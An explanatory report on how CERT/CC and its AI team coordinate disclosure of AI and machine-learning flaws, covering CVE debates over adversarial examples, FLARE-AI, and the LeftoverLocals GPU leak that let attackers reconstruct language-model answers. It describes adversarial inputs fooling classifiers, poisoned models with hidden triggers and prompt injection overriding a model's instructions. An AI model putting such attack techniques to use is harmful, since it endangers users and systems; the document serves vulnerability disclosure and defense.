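# How Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center handles vulnerabilities in AI and machine learning

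## What does CERT/CC do when someone reports a flaw in an AI system?

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) that collects reports of security flaws in computer products, passes them to the companies able to fix them, and then tells the public. It began in 1988 as a response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled a large part of the early internet. The SEI is a research center that Carnegie Mellon runs for the US government with funding from the Department of War (Turri, 2026, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*). A civilian agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sponsors CERT/CC's website, according to the site. CERT/CC makes none of the products it receives reports about and cannot order anyone to repair them. Most of its leverage comes from the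 fact that it will eventually publish the flaws.

CERT/CC takes reports about AI systems through the same web form as reports about browsers or routers, and handles them with the same steps, a process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes CVD as a loop in which someone who knows about a flaw keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one." CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

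### From report to published note

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular program for running language models will execute any code that an attacker hides in a model file. CERT/CC recommends that the researcher try contacting the developer directly. If the developer doesn't answer, or the researcher suspects that other products have the same flaw, the researcher can use CERT/CC's form to ask for help.

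CERT/CC's reporting form is fairly long. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and counted 13 required fields in CERT/CC's form, against 5 in Anthropic's and 18 to 20 in CISA's. CERT/CC's was one of only three that accepted anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, which coordinators told the researchers they need to know to prioritize cases.

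A researcher who submits the form agrees that CERT/CC has the final say over the coordination and what appears on its site. The researcher still owns the information and may publish it elsewhere at any time.

Analysts then try to confirm the report and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports, for instance because the flaw is minor or they have no time. Reports about AI systems can be difficult to confirm. According to CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, an analyst may be able to observe only the system's inputs and outputs, and even the developers may not understand how it works.

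If CERT/CC accepts the case, it looks for the product's vendor and forwards the report as soon as practical. It includes the researcher's name and contact details unless the researcher objects. The vendor reads the report and replies through VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), CERT/CC's online platform for handling cases. CERT/CC wants to know whether the vulnerability is real, whether a recent or upcoming release already fixes it, when a fix might be ready if not, and whether the vendor needs more information. A vendor that disputes the report should explain why.

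The model-file example has an obvious vendor to contact, but some AI flaws do not. CERT/CC's 2020 note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model to reduce its errors, concerned a technique that no single company owns. Other flaws do have a vendor, but one that has never dealt with an outside security report. The *Guide* compares these vendors' reactions to the stages of grief, from denial to acceptance.

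While the vendor works on a fix, the details stay under embargo, with a standard period of 45 days. CERT/CC then publishes them even if there is no patch. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule in an email to a security mailing list. It took effect on October 9, 2000, and is still in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Under the policy, the 45 days start with the initial report, but under CERT/CC's guidance for reporters and vendors, they start when CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor. The two dates should usually be close, but the difference could matter when CERT/CC has trouble identifying the vendor.

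The 45-day period is a default, and CERT/CC negotiates dates with vendors. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw will likely shorten the period, and a flaw whose repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system will lengthen it. CERT/CC's policy says that 45 days is already tough for a large organization, and that announcing a flaw needlessly early, with no sign of attacks, may not serve public safety. It defends having a deadline on the grounds that if nobody responsible publishes, the people who find flaws often feel they must go public themselves to force the vendor to act. This reasoning is based on CERT/CC's long experience with ordinary software. What an AI vendor should do with the time is less settled, since CERT/CC admits it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability in an AI system would mean.

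During the embargo, CERT/CC may share information about the flaw with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including outside experts, its sponsors, operators of critical infrastructure, and vendors whose own products turn out not to be vulnerable.

If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps develop and test the patch where necessary. It also helps notify "downstream" vendors, which in the example are the companies that build the model-running program into their own products. Where possible, these companies get the patch privately before the flaw is made public. A vendor that finds a flaw in an open-source library shared by many products can also start this process by asking CERT/CC to contact the other vendors, anonymously if it prefers.

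If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to alert the downstream vendors before the disclosure date, sends the silent vendor a reminder, and then publishes an advisory. The advisory may include advice on limiting the damage but no patch. Not replying doesn't delay publication, and the vendor loses the chance to correct mistakes in the text.

CERT/CC normally sends a draft advisory to the vendor and the researcher for comment one to two weeks before publication. The final advisory, called a vulnerability note, has a number that starts with VU# and credits the researcher unless the researcher asks otherwise. Vendors can add a statement before or after publication, and CERT/CC includes it word for word, even if the vendor rejects CERT/CC's assessment. CERT/CC does not publish a note for every case it accepts.

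### Notes, CVE IDs and CWE entries

Before publication, someone also has to give the flaw a CVE ID, an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign one, and only within its stated scope, such as a company's own products. CERT/CC is a CNA, but it prefers that vendors who are also CNAs assign the IDs for flaws in their own products. It assigns the ID itself when no affected vendor is a CNA, when a vendor that is a CNA declines or is unable to do so, or when a case involves several vendors, it is unclear who should assign the ID, and waiting would delay coordination.

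A recent case from ordinary software shows how notes and CVE IDs differ. On November 16, 2026, CERT/CC published VU#604762, *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)*. Apple's file system can treat two spellings of a file name, one with "ß" and one with "ss," as the same name. Several archive tools and packaging systems compare names byte by byte, so they treat the two spellings as different names. An attacker can use the alternative spelling to get a file past a tool's list of protected names, and the file system then writes it over the protected file.

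CERT/CC covered the problem in one vulnerability note because the products share the same mistake. Multiple vendors assigned CVE IDs for it and issued patches. A note may cover one CVE ID, several or none.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistakes rather than flaws in particular products. CWE-20, for example, covers improper input validation, a broad category that could include the archive tools' faulty check of file names and many unrelated flaws. An administrator can look up a CVE ID to learn whether a particular version of a program needs a patch. A CWE entry doesn't contain that information, but it can help a programmer avoid the mistake in future.

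Vulnerability databases, scanning tools and patching rules all depend on the CVE ID. After publication, the vendor or CERT/CC sends a record to the CVE list, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue, publishes an entry under the same ID. Organizations find out what needs patching by running scanning tools on their computers, and these tools mostly look for flaws already in such databases. Nextgov's *CISA officials commit to supporting top vulnerability cataloging program* (2025), published after the program's funding nearly lapsed that April, called CVE the de facto worldwide standard for identifying vulnerabilities. In 2021, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using, and a flaw needed a CVE ID to be included.

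A flaw without an ID can be public, serious and well documented, and still not show up in a scan. This is a particular problem for AI because CVE, the NVD and CERT/CC's own notes developed around traditional operating systems and programs. CERT/CC says this history heavily biases all three, and it expects the gap in coverage to last for some time. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, a CISA directive in August 2026 said that CVE is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities and that agencies should still deal with the ones it misses.

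### What AISIRT adds

CERT/CC's analysts know software, but some AI reports also require expertise in machine learning. In November 2023 the SEI announced an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to provide that expertise. The idea dated from that summer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes a team led by the SEI that draws on experts in security, AI and machine learning from across the university. The team analyzes threats and incidents involving AI systems, especially in defense, national security and other critical infrastructure, and researches how to respond to them.

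The AISIRT announcement directed people who had found an AI vulnerability to CERT/CC's existing form, so the main change for them was who would read the report.

The announcement said that SEI experts were already working on AI vulnerabilities that adversaries might exploit, but it gave no count of cases. Around the same time, in Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, the director of CERT said it had received "numerous" reports, including attacks on the data supply chain, attacks on algorithms, and defects in hardware and software. There were also scans in which outsiders probed AI systems to learn about their models and frameworks. The vulnerability reports are some evidence of demand for the service, but all of them were still under embargo, and outsiders could not judge how serious the cases were or how many involved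 the AI itself rather than the ordinary software around it.

### FLARE-AI and flaws that several vendors share

CERT/CC can only coordinate a response to flaws it learns about, and many AI flaws are reported to just one company or to no one. This matters especially for AI because a trick that defeats one language model often works on others, and because many products run on the same few underlying models. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT and is the SEI's technical director of threat analysis, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a person who spots a flaw in one system is "not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators" for the same weakness. The company that receives the report has little reason to tell its competitors, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers do.

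McIlvenny spoke at a 2024 workshop on third-party AI evaluation, the testing of AI systems by people who neither work for the developer nor have a contract with it. Participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs at AI companies, and better ways to share findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by McIlvenny and 33 co-authors, followed in 2025.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, two of the paper's other authors, summarizes its proposals. Developers should promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and should set up proper channels for reports, where many now offer only an email address. Researchers should file standard reports that identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, they should also include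 how often the bad output appears, since a model may give different answers to the same prompt. The paper's largest proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive these reports and route them to everyone affected. CERT/CC has long done similar work for software, but the proposed center would cover safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security.

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source web form, puts part of that plan into practice. Its developers consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, including two experts from CERT/CC, and released it on July 1, 2026. McIlvenny advised the project and co-wrote the paper describing it with SEI software engineer Greg Strom and others.

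On the FLARE-AI form, the reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are mandatory, compared with CERT/CC's 13, though a reporter can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a report in a format that other software can read. The reporter can download it or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and incident databases that the system suggests based on the answers.

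FLARE-AI can convert a report into CERT/CC's format, and VINCE is one of the places it can send reports, through a connection Strom worked on. CERT/CC and AISIRT staff then review the report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors. McIlvenny expects this to give AI flaws CVE IDs, vulnerability notes and the cross-vendor check they now lack. FLARE-AI accepts any flaw that violates a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whereas CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities. A report that a chatbot gives biased answers would fit FLARE-AI but probably belong in an incident database rather than with CERT/CC, and the routing system tries to sort reports accordingly.

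It is still hard to say how much of this works in practice. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the system at launch as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Longpre and colleagues had tried prototypes with security researchers, who filed real flaws they had found earlier, but left for future work whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Some of those researchers worried about a flood of near-identical reports that differ only in the wording of a prompt. Easier reporting would then mean more sorting for recipients, including CERT/CC, which already turns away valid reports when it lacks the time.

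## Do flaws in learning algorithms and trained models fit the CVE system?

In March 2020 CERT/CC published VU#425163, a vulnerability note about gradient descent. It warns that an attacker can force a neural network trained with gradient descent to give wrong answers if the attacker can influence what it classifies. Researchers had known about the problem for years, and no vendor could patch it. CERT/CC published the note without a CVE ID, and three of its four authors then helped work out whether it should have had one.

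### What VU#425163 describes

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it a label, such as a person's name. In the note's formal statement, x is the input written as a list of numbers, y is its label, and f(θ, x) is a neural network whose behavior depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, θ. A loss function, L, measures how wrong the network's answer is. The ideal settings, θ*, have the lowest expected loss:

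θ* = arg min_θ E[L(f(θ, x), y)]

Finding θ* often takes more computation than anyone can afford. Developers use stochastic gradient descent instead, which repeatedly adjusts θ in a direction that reduces the loss on a few examples, and they stop at an approximation, θ̂, that is good enough. The vulnerability is in the resulting network. Given an input x that the network labels y, an attacker can find an altered input x′ such that

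|x′ − x| < ε, and yet f(θ̂, x′) = y′

Here ε is a limit on the size of the change, and y′ is a wrong label of the attacker's choice.

CERT/CC calls ε "arbitrary," which is too strong if it means that any change will do, however tiny. A neural network's output normally varies continuously with its input, so an input that isn't on the border between two labels can withstand some very small change. It is more defensible to say that the change can be too small for a person to notice. Some of the note's examples involve changes that are easy to see. Researchers fooled face recognition with eyeglass frames, and in March 2019 researchers made a Tesla on a closed course change lanes by putting stickers on the road. In another example, speech-recognition software transcribes an audio clip as whatever the attacker wants.

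The attacks CERT/CC knew of took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time. They generally get easier as the attacker learns more about the model or its training data.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, but gave two pieces of general advice. One is adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. This makes attacks significantly harder but not impossible. The other is defense in depth, which means adding other protections around the model instead of relying on the model alone to resist attacks. CERT/CC also warned against cleaning up inputs before the model receives them, or hiding the gradients that help attackers search for x′, because neither works against an attacker who expects it.

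The note lacks much of the information in an ordinary note. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the flaw is generic. The note also has no usable score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. It shows a 0, but every component is blank, so the 0 doesn't mean that CERT/CC considered the flaw harmless. Without a CVE ID, the flaw also wouldn't show up in scans.

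### What if algorithms had CVE IDs?

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explored this question as a thought experiment. Academics who attack learning algorithms had little contact with the people who run systems built on them. Spring and colleagues hoped a CVE ID would give both groups a common way to refer to a problem, though they didn't expect the ID to fix anything. Ordinary programming mistakes in machine learning software, such as memory errors in Google's TensorFlow library, already received CVE IDs without difficulty.

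An algorithm had also received a CVE ID before. CVE-2004-2761 covers MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, because attackers can create different files with the same fingerprint. MD5 has a standards body that can act as its vendor, which mattered because the CNA rules in force in 2020 required a CNA to accept a product owner's view that something was a vulnerability. Gradient descent has many variants and no owner. The closest thing to a vendor is the researchers who published it, and Spring and colleagues thought it made little sense to hold those researchers responsible for maintenance. Spring and colleagues didn't think this ruled out a CVE ID, since people also find vulnerabilities in abandoned software.

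Under the rules, a CNA was also supposed to recognize a vulnerability if an issue violated a product's security policy. This criterion is hard to apply to a classifier, which makes some mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. Spring and colleagues suggested that the acceptable error rate could serve as the policy. Suppose a company tolerates a malware detector that misses one malicious file in a thousand. An attacker who can reliably produce files that it misses has violated the policy, even though no single miss would. Spring and colleagues concede that security analysts can find statistical policies like this hard to reason about. But the rules also let a CNA recognize any newly reported flaw with a negative impact, and gradient descent would surely cause harm in some systems.

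The number of CVE IDs depended on whether anyone knew how to use the algorithm securely. Computer arithmetic with decimals produces rounding errors, but programmers know how to avoid trouble with them, so each program that mishandles them receives its own ID. No one knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the rules required one ID to cover all affected products, as they did for an unavoidable flaw in a communications protocol.

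The remaining rules were easier to satisfy. The flaw was public, CERT/CC's scope covered it, and anyone could use the algorithm. The rules did not allow CNAs to consider anything else, so on a plain reading VU#425163 should have received a CVE ID.

Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts still thought a CWE entry or something similar might suit the flaw better. They repeatedly raised its lack of an owner. They also pointed out that some models rarely process anything an attacker controls, so a product that uses gradient descent isn't necessarily exploitable. Finally, many organizations require their staff to fix flaws with CVE IDs promptly. Because the only known remedy here was defense in depth, an ID could leave staff with an overdue task they couldn't finish. CWE-1039 already covered the general problem of automated recognition systems that don't adequately detect or handle manipulated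 inputs.

I think the objection about deadlines is the most practical of these, though it is more about how organizations use CVE IDs than whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

 

Even if a flawed algorithm has a CVE ID, scans might miss the affected systems, because vendors rarely disclose which algorithms they use. Some might refuse to, claiming the choice as a trade secret. Spring and colleagues consider the possibility that algorithms get CVE IDs but nobody ever connects them to a deployed system.

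### Why the flaw scores 10.0

Spring and colleagues also tried to fill in the score that the note had left blank, using CVSS version 3.1. They assumed an attack on a self-driving car because CVSS scores are meant to reflect the "reasonable worst case."

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | An attacker can submit misleading inputs remotely |
| Attack complexity | Low | Attackers can automate the attack |
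| Privileges required | None | The attacker doesn't have to log in |
| User interaction | None | The user doesn't have to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | Fooling the model changes what the car does |
| Confidentiality | None | The example ignores any leak of data |
| Integrity | High | The attacker controls the model's answer |
| Availability | High | The car could crash |

CVSS converts each value into a number. The first four give an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The last three combine as 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.56), or about 0.81, which the formula for a changed scope converts to an impact of about 5.8. Adding exploitability and impact and multiplying by 1.08, again because the scope changed, gives about 10.4. The final score is 10.0, the maximum on the scale.

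The score depends heavily on the car, even though the algorithm and its flaw stay the same. Without the crash, the availability impact drops to "none" and the score to 8.6. If the model only sorts vacation photos, so that a mistake does little damage and affects no other system, the score is 5.3.

Spring and colleagues thought 10.0 was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They suspected CVSS was the problem, because an algorithm can be part of almost anything, so it is hard to say which worst case is reasonable. People had already complained that CVSS worked badly for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots. The paper recommends a method Spring had helped develop, in which stakeholders set priorities according to their own circumstances.

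### What if trained models had CVE IDs?

The paper's other thought experiment assigns the ID to a model object, meaning a trained model stored as a file. Its example is a T-shirt that other researchers designed with a pattern to stop two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from detecting the person wearing it. Those researchers hadn't said exactly which model files they used, but Spring and colleagues concluded that at least two publicly available ones were vulnerable. They named the imaginary entry "CVE-tee."

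A model file is much more like an ordinary product than gradient descent is. It has a version, and people may use it for years. The YOLOv2 files, for example, had been available since 2016. Advice about a flaw in a model file can also be more specific. A site that uses YOLOv2 to spot intruders could require everyone to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt.

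Every newly released model would have an open CVE ID, because no one knew how to make a trained model safe from an attacker who understood its defenses. Developers had rebuilt Faster R-CNN in several programming frameworks, and tracking all the versions and their derivatives would take considerable work. Most of the IDs would probably have "critical" scores above 9.0. Researchers might think an ID reflected badly on their models and stop sharing them, which would hurt the people who study and improve those models.

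Spring and colleagues estimated that IDs for models would add at most several hundred entries a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE IDs assigned in 2019. Their estimate now looks low, because developers release many modified copies of popular language models. It would hold only if many copies could share an ID.

The paper makes no final recommendation on either kind of ID, but it concludes that security teams and machine learning researchers should build better ways to communicate, whatever happens to the CVE list.

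### NVIDIA's case against IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the firmer position that a model which misclassifies a manipulated image is still doing the calculation its developers trained it to do. In NVIDIA's view, the flaw is in an application that gives attackers free access to the model or trusts its answers too much. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the CVE ID goes to the application that failed to check the form's input.

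NVIDIA proposes asking two questions before assigning an ID to a model: has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and is the problem specific enough to that model for an ID to help users fix it? It says the answer to both is almost always no. Its one exception is a model deliberately poisoned during training, for example to mislabel any image containing a hidden trigger. With an ID, users could identify the bad file and stop using it.

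NVIDIA has an interest in whether model flaws get CVE IDs. It publishes AI models, so model-level IDs would give it more flaws to track and explain to customers. But it also makes frameworks that run models, and it wants many of the IDs assigned to such frameworks.

The SQL comparison is weak because programmers know how to stop SQL injection, whereas CERT/CC warns in its note that filtering a classifier's inputs fails against an attacker who expects the filter. An ID assigned to the application would therefore point to a vendor who can limit the damage but may be unable to remove the flaw. Sometimes the remedy is a change to the model itself, as when Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, by improving the machine learning models.

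NVIDIA makes a stronger point when it asks what users would do with the ID. An ID for gradient descent would give them the same general advice about every model. Even the specific remedies for the T-shirt, which are uniforms and infrared cameras, change the system around the detector rather than the model. The best argument for giving the model an ID is that many products may contain that model. One entry could alert all of their vendors, as already happens with flaws in shared software libraries. With IDs for applications, someone has to identify each affected product.

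### What the CVE Program's rules allow

The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on August 25, 2026, doesn't exclude models or algorithms. Its definition of a vulnerability includes both harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which NVIDIA emphasizes, and CERT/CC's broader wording about violating a security policy. CNAs must not decide a case solely because it involves AI. At a 2024 workshop, the CVE Program (2024) summed up this technology-neutral approach as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

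Several of the rules support the 2020 reasoning about gradient descent. CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists, which conflicts with NVIDIA's view that CVE IDs are for fixable weaknesses. They must use a single ID when there is no secure way to use something, and should lean toward assigning an ID when they can't reach a clear decision. The main obstacle is that a CVE record must identify at least one affected product, using information such as a supplier, name, version or date. Gradient descent fits this requirement poorly, although the rules still cite the MD5 entry as a valid example.

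A model file can meet the product requirement more easily, but the T-shirt example might still not qualify as a vulnerability. The CVE Program says that bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique shouldn't normally count as one, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a particular implementation has its own flaw. A CNA could reasonably treat an object detector as such a technique. It is also unclear how many IDs a family of modified models would need, because under the rules the count depends on whether products share vulnerable code, and a model consists largely of learned numbers. The rules do allow IDs for products that someone has modified to be malicious, which is consistent with NVIDIA's exception for poisoned models.

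The program has been working on more specific guidance. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), its AI working group was asking whether poor output could be a vulnerability, and whether it mattered if a customer used a model for something outside its training. The group also didn't know how to record versions of an online service that changes every day. By October 2025 it had a draft playbook covering problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a language model's instructions. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. This view is close to NVIDIA's position but allows for exceptions.

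A flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, is an example of the application approach. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page links the flaw's CVE record to CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection. The record lists the affected GitLab versions and the CWE entry covers the general problem, much as the CERT/CC analysts had wanted.

### How many CVE records concern AI?

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. A system of AI agents sorted them into flaws unrelated to AI, traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and attacks on AI itself. The system followed an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticizes it. It then matched the attacks on AI to a list of attack types from the US standards agency NIST.

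Only about 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, related to AI. Supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records, and attacks on AI made up 0.52%, or about 670 records. Maugeri found more disclosures relevant to attacks on AI from 2024 onward, but some of NIST's attack types remained underrepresented.

These figures fit the view that the CVE system mostly captures ordinary software flaws, even in AI products. But the smaller number is sensitive to labeling errors. If the agents wrongly labeled just 0.5% of the unrelated records as attacks on AI, they would add about 630 false matches. The categories also don't separate flaws in models from flaws in applications, so they can't settle the dispute with NVIDIA. A search of CVE records also misses problems like VU#425163, which never received a CVE ID.

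## How was the LeftoverLocals leak disclosed across GPU makers?

LeftoverLocals is a flaw in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI models. It let one program read data that another had left on the chip, sometimes enough to reconstruct a language model's answer to someone else. CERT/CC had to coordinate with seven GPU makers at once. Tyler Sorensen, an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found the flaw while working for the security company Trail of Bits, whose *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes the flaw and its disclosure.

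### How one program could read another's data

A GPU contains many small processors, called compute units, that work at the same time. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large graphics card, has 84, while one of Qualcomm's phone GPUs has 8. Each compute unit has a small, fast store called local memory, where a program keeps numbers it uses repeatedly.

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Most GPU kernels are short and do a single operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, so an application launches many of them in a row. When several applications share a GPU, it generally finishes one kernel before starting the next, which may belong to a different application or user. On the affected GPUs, nothing reliably erased local memory between kernels, so the next kernel could read what the last one had left there. Operating systems normally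 prevent this in a computer's main memory.

Language models are at particular risk because they spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and GPU software speeds this up by copying pieces of the tables into local memory. Most of the pieces are too small to reveal much about the conversation. But the input to the model's final step, which produces the next word, took up only about 4 KB in Trail of Bits' test, so all of it fit in local memory. To turn this input into a word, an attacker also needs the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. These are too large to steal this way, but anyone can download the weights of an open model, and the leaked pieces are enough to identify which model it is.

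### What Trail of Bits demonstrated

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), a paper version of the company's account, describes an attack on a 7-billion-parameter model running on the RX 7900 XT with llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. Each time the attacker's kernel ran, it could collect about 5.5 MB, all of the card's local memory (84 compute units with 64 KB each). Over the model's roughly 33 layers, the leak added up to about 181 MB per query.

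This was enough to reconstruct the answer closely. Some words were missing, repeated or wrong, and one error replaced a word with "Facebook" in a text that mentioned similar companies.

The researchers made the attack easier by replacing llama.cpp's code for one type of multiplication with their own, which kept the whole input in local memory. They say their version follows standard GPU programming practice and that a more complex attack could work without the change. The demonstration is good evidence of a risk to software written in this style, but it doesn't show the attack working on unmodified llama.cpp.

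In simpler tests, one program filled local memory with a known number and another looked for it. The number leaked on eight devices: an iPhone 12 Pro, a third-generation iPad Air, an M2 MacBook Air, three AMD GPUs and two Android phones with Qualcomm chips. The researchers couldn't confirm a leak on six others: three with Arm GPUs and one each with GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel and Imagination Technologies. The paper's tables therefore list 14 devices, although its text says 11.

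An attacker must already be able to run a program on the same machine while the victim is using the GPU. The program doesn't usually need special privileges. The victim is unlikely to notice, because GPUs don't log this kind of reading. Trail of Bits saw the leak on Linux servers with several users and between containers, which are meant to keep applications separate.

Other settings looked safer. The researchers thought large cloud providers were unlikely to let customers share a GPU without physically dividing it, but they couldn't confirm this. On phones, a malicious app could listen only if it ran side by side with the victim's app or the user switched quickly between the two, not from the background. Websites couldn't use the flaw because WebGPU, the framework that gives them access to local memory, clears that memory first.

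The flaw's CVSS score is 6.5 out of 10, which is rated "medium." The need for local access lowers the score, while the possible loss of confidential data raises it.

### From the report to publication

CERT/CC initially planned to publish on December 11, 2023, 91 days after it started contacting vendors and about twice its standard 45 days. Trail of Bits later extended the embargo by five weeks. The dates below come mostly from Trail of Bits. The date CERT/CC reserved the CVE ID comes from GCVE (2024), a vulnerability database with a copy of the CVE record.

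| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 8, 2023 | Trail of Bits reports the flaw to CERT/CC |
| September 11 | CERT/CC acknowledges the report and starts contacting vendors |
| September 14 | AMD acknowledges the report, and CERT/CC reserves CVE-2023-4969 |
| September 15 | Qualcomm acknowledges the report |
| September 22 | The Khronos Group, which maintains GPU programming standards, receives the report |
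| September 29 | NVIDIA replies that the flaw doesn't affect its devices |
| November 22 | Trail of Bits moves publication to January 16 because vendors want more time |
| December | Imagination gives its customers a fixed driver release |
| January 11, 2024 | Trail of Bits learns that Qualcomm has a patch for some devices, and Google says ChromeOS fixes are coming on January 16 |
| January 13 | Apple replies that its A17 and M3 processors contain fixes |
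| January 14 | Google tells Trail of Bits that some Imagination GPUs leak |
| January 16 | CERT/CC publishes VU#446598 and the CVE record, and Trail of Bits publishes its findings |

The leak became public 130 days after it was reported, though Trail of Bits says vendors had 125 days to test their products and prepare fixes. The extension gave Imagination and Qualcomm time to release patches, but AMD still had none on January 16.

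Apple did not reply to repeated attempts to reach it through CERT/CC until three days before publication. When Trail of Bits retested Apple devices on January 10, the iPad no longer leaked but the MacBook Air still did. Apple may have been working on the flaw without telling the researchers, or an unrelated change may have fixed the iPad.

The Khronos Group maintains OpenCL and Vulkan, two standards for writing programs that run on different makers' chips. It put Trail of Bits in touch with affected vendors and discussed specifications and testing with the researchers. Vulkan's specification already required GPU software to respect an operating system's rules on which programs may see each other's memory. Trail of Bits believed that several platforms clearly broke this requirement and that no standard test would have caught them. Khronos said it was considering changes to its specifications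 and conformance tests. Trail of Bits disclosed that Sorensen had been an invited member of Khronos since 2019, with Google's sponsorship.

Vulkan also had a feature that could clear local memory. Khronos Group's *VK KHR zero initialize workgroup memory* explains that programs such as web browsers use it when they run untrusted code. A browser can turn the feature on for a website's code, but an attacker who writes an ordinary program can leave it off.

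### Which makers were affected?

| Maker | Leak in Trail of Bits' tests? | Response by publication |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Confirmed the flaw and was still working on a fix |
| Apple | Yes | Said newer processors contained fixes |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Patched some devices |
| Imagination | No, but Google saw it on other devices | Released a fix in December |
| Intel | No | Did not reply to Trail of Bits |
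| NVIDIA | No | Said its devices were unaffected |
| Arm | Unclear | Said its devices were unaffected |

Arm's results were unclear because its GPUs returned leftover data, but not the number the researchers had planted. Arm examined them and concluded that the data came from the same program that read it. Trail of Bits suggests NVIDIA may have avoided the flaw because academics had already found similar leaks in its GPUs.

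LeftoverLocals affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Trail of Bits names all four makers, but the overview of CERT/CC's note leaves out Imagination. The three makers in the overview are those whose devices leaked in Trail of Bits' own tests. The evidence about Imagination came from Google and reached Trail of Bits two days before publication. The machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note does mark Imagination as affected and includes the company's statement about its fix. Qualcomm is in the overview but missing from the vendor list.

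Trail of Bits says it never heard from Intel and saw no leak on the Intel hardware it tested, which was one small computer. CERT/CC's note lists Intel as "not affected" but includes no statement from the company. Intel may have given CERT/CC its status without writing to the researchers, or CERT/CC may have relied on the researchers' tests. Testing one computer can't show that all of Intel's GPUs are unaffected.

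CERT/CC also lists Microsoft as unaffected, but Microsoft said only that it considers the behavior "to be by design." That could mean its products have the behavior and Microsoft accepts it.

### What happened to the fixes?

AMD took the longest to release its fix. According to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*, AMD planned to release it in March 2024. The rollout began that May, according to AMD's bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*. The Windows driver for the RX 7000 series, which includes the card Trail of Bits used in its demonstration, came out on June 5, 2025, almost 17 months after the leak became public.

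AMD's fix is an operating mode that an administrator has to turn on. It stops different programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears leftover data between them. *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, confirms that on Linux the mode also clears local memory. Running programs one at a time matters because some AMD drivers already cleared local memory in a separate step, but an attacker's GPU kernel could run before that step.

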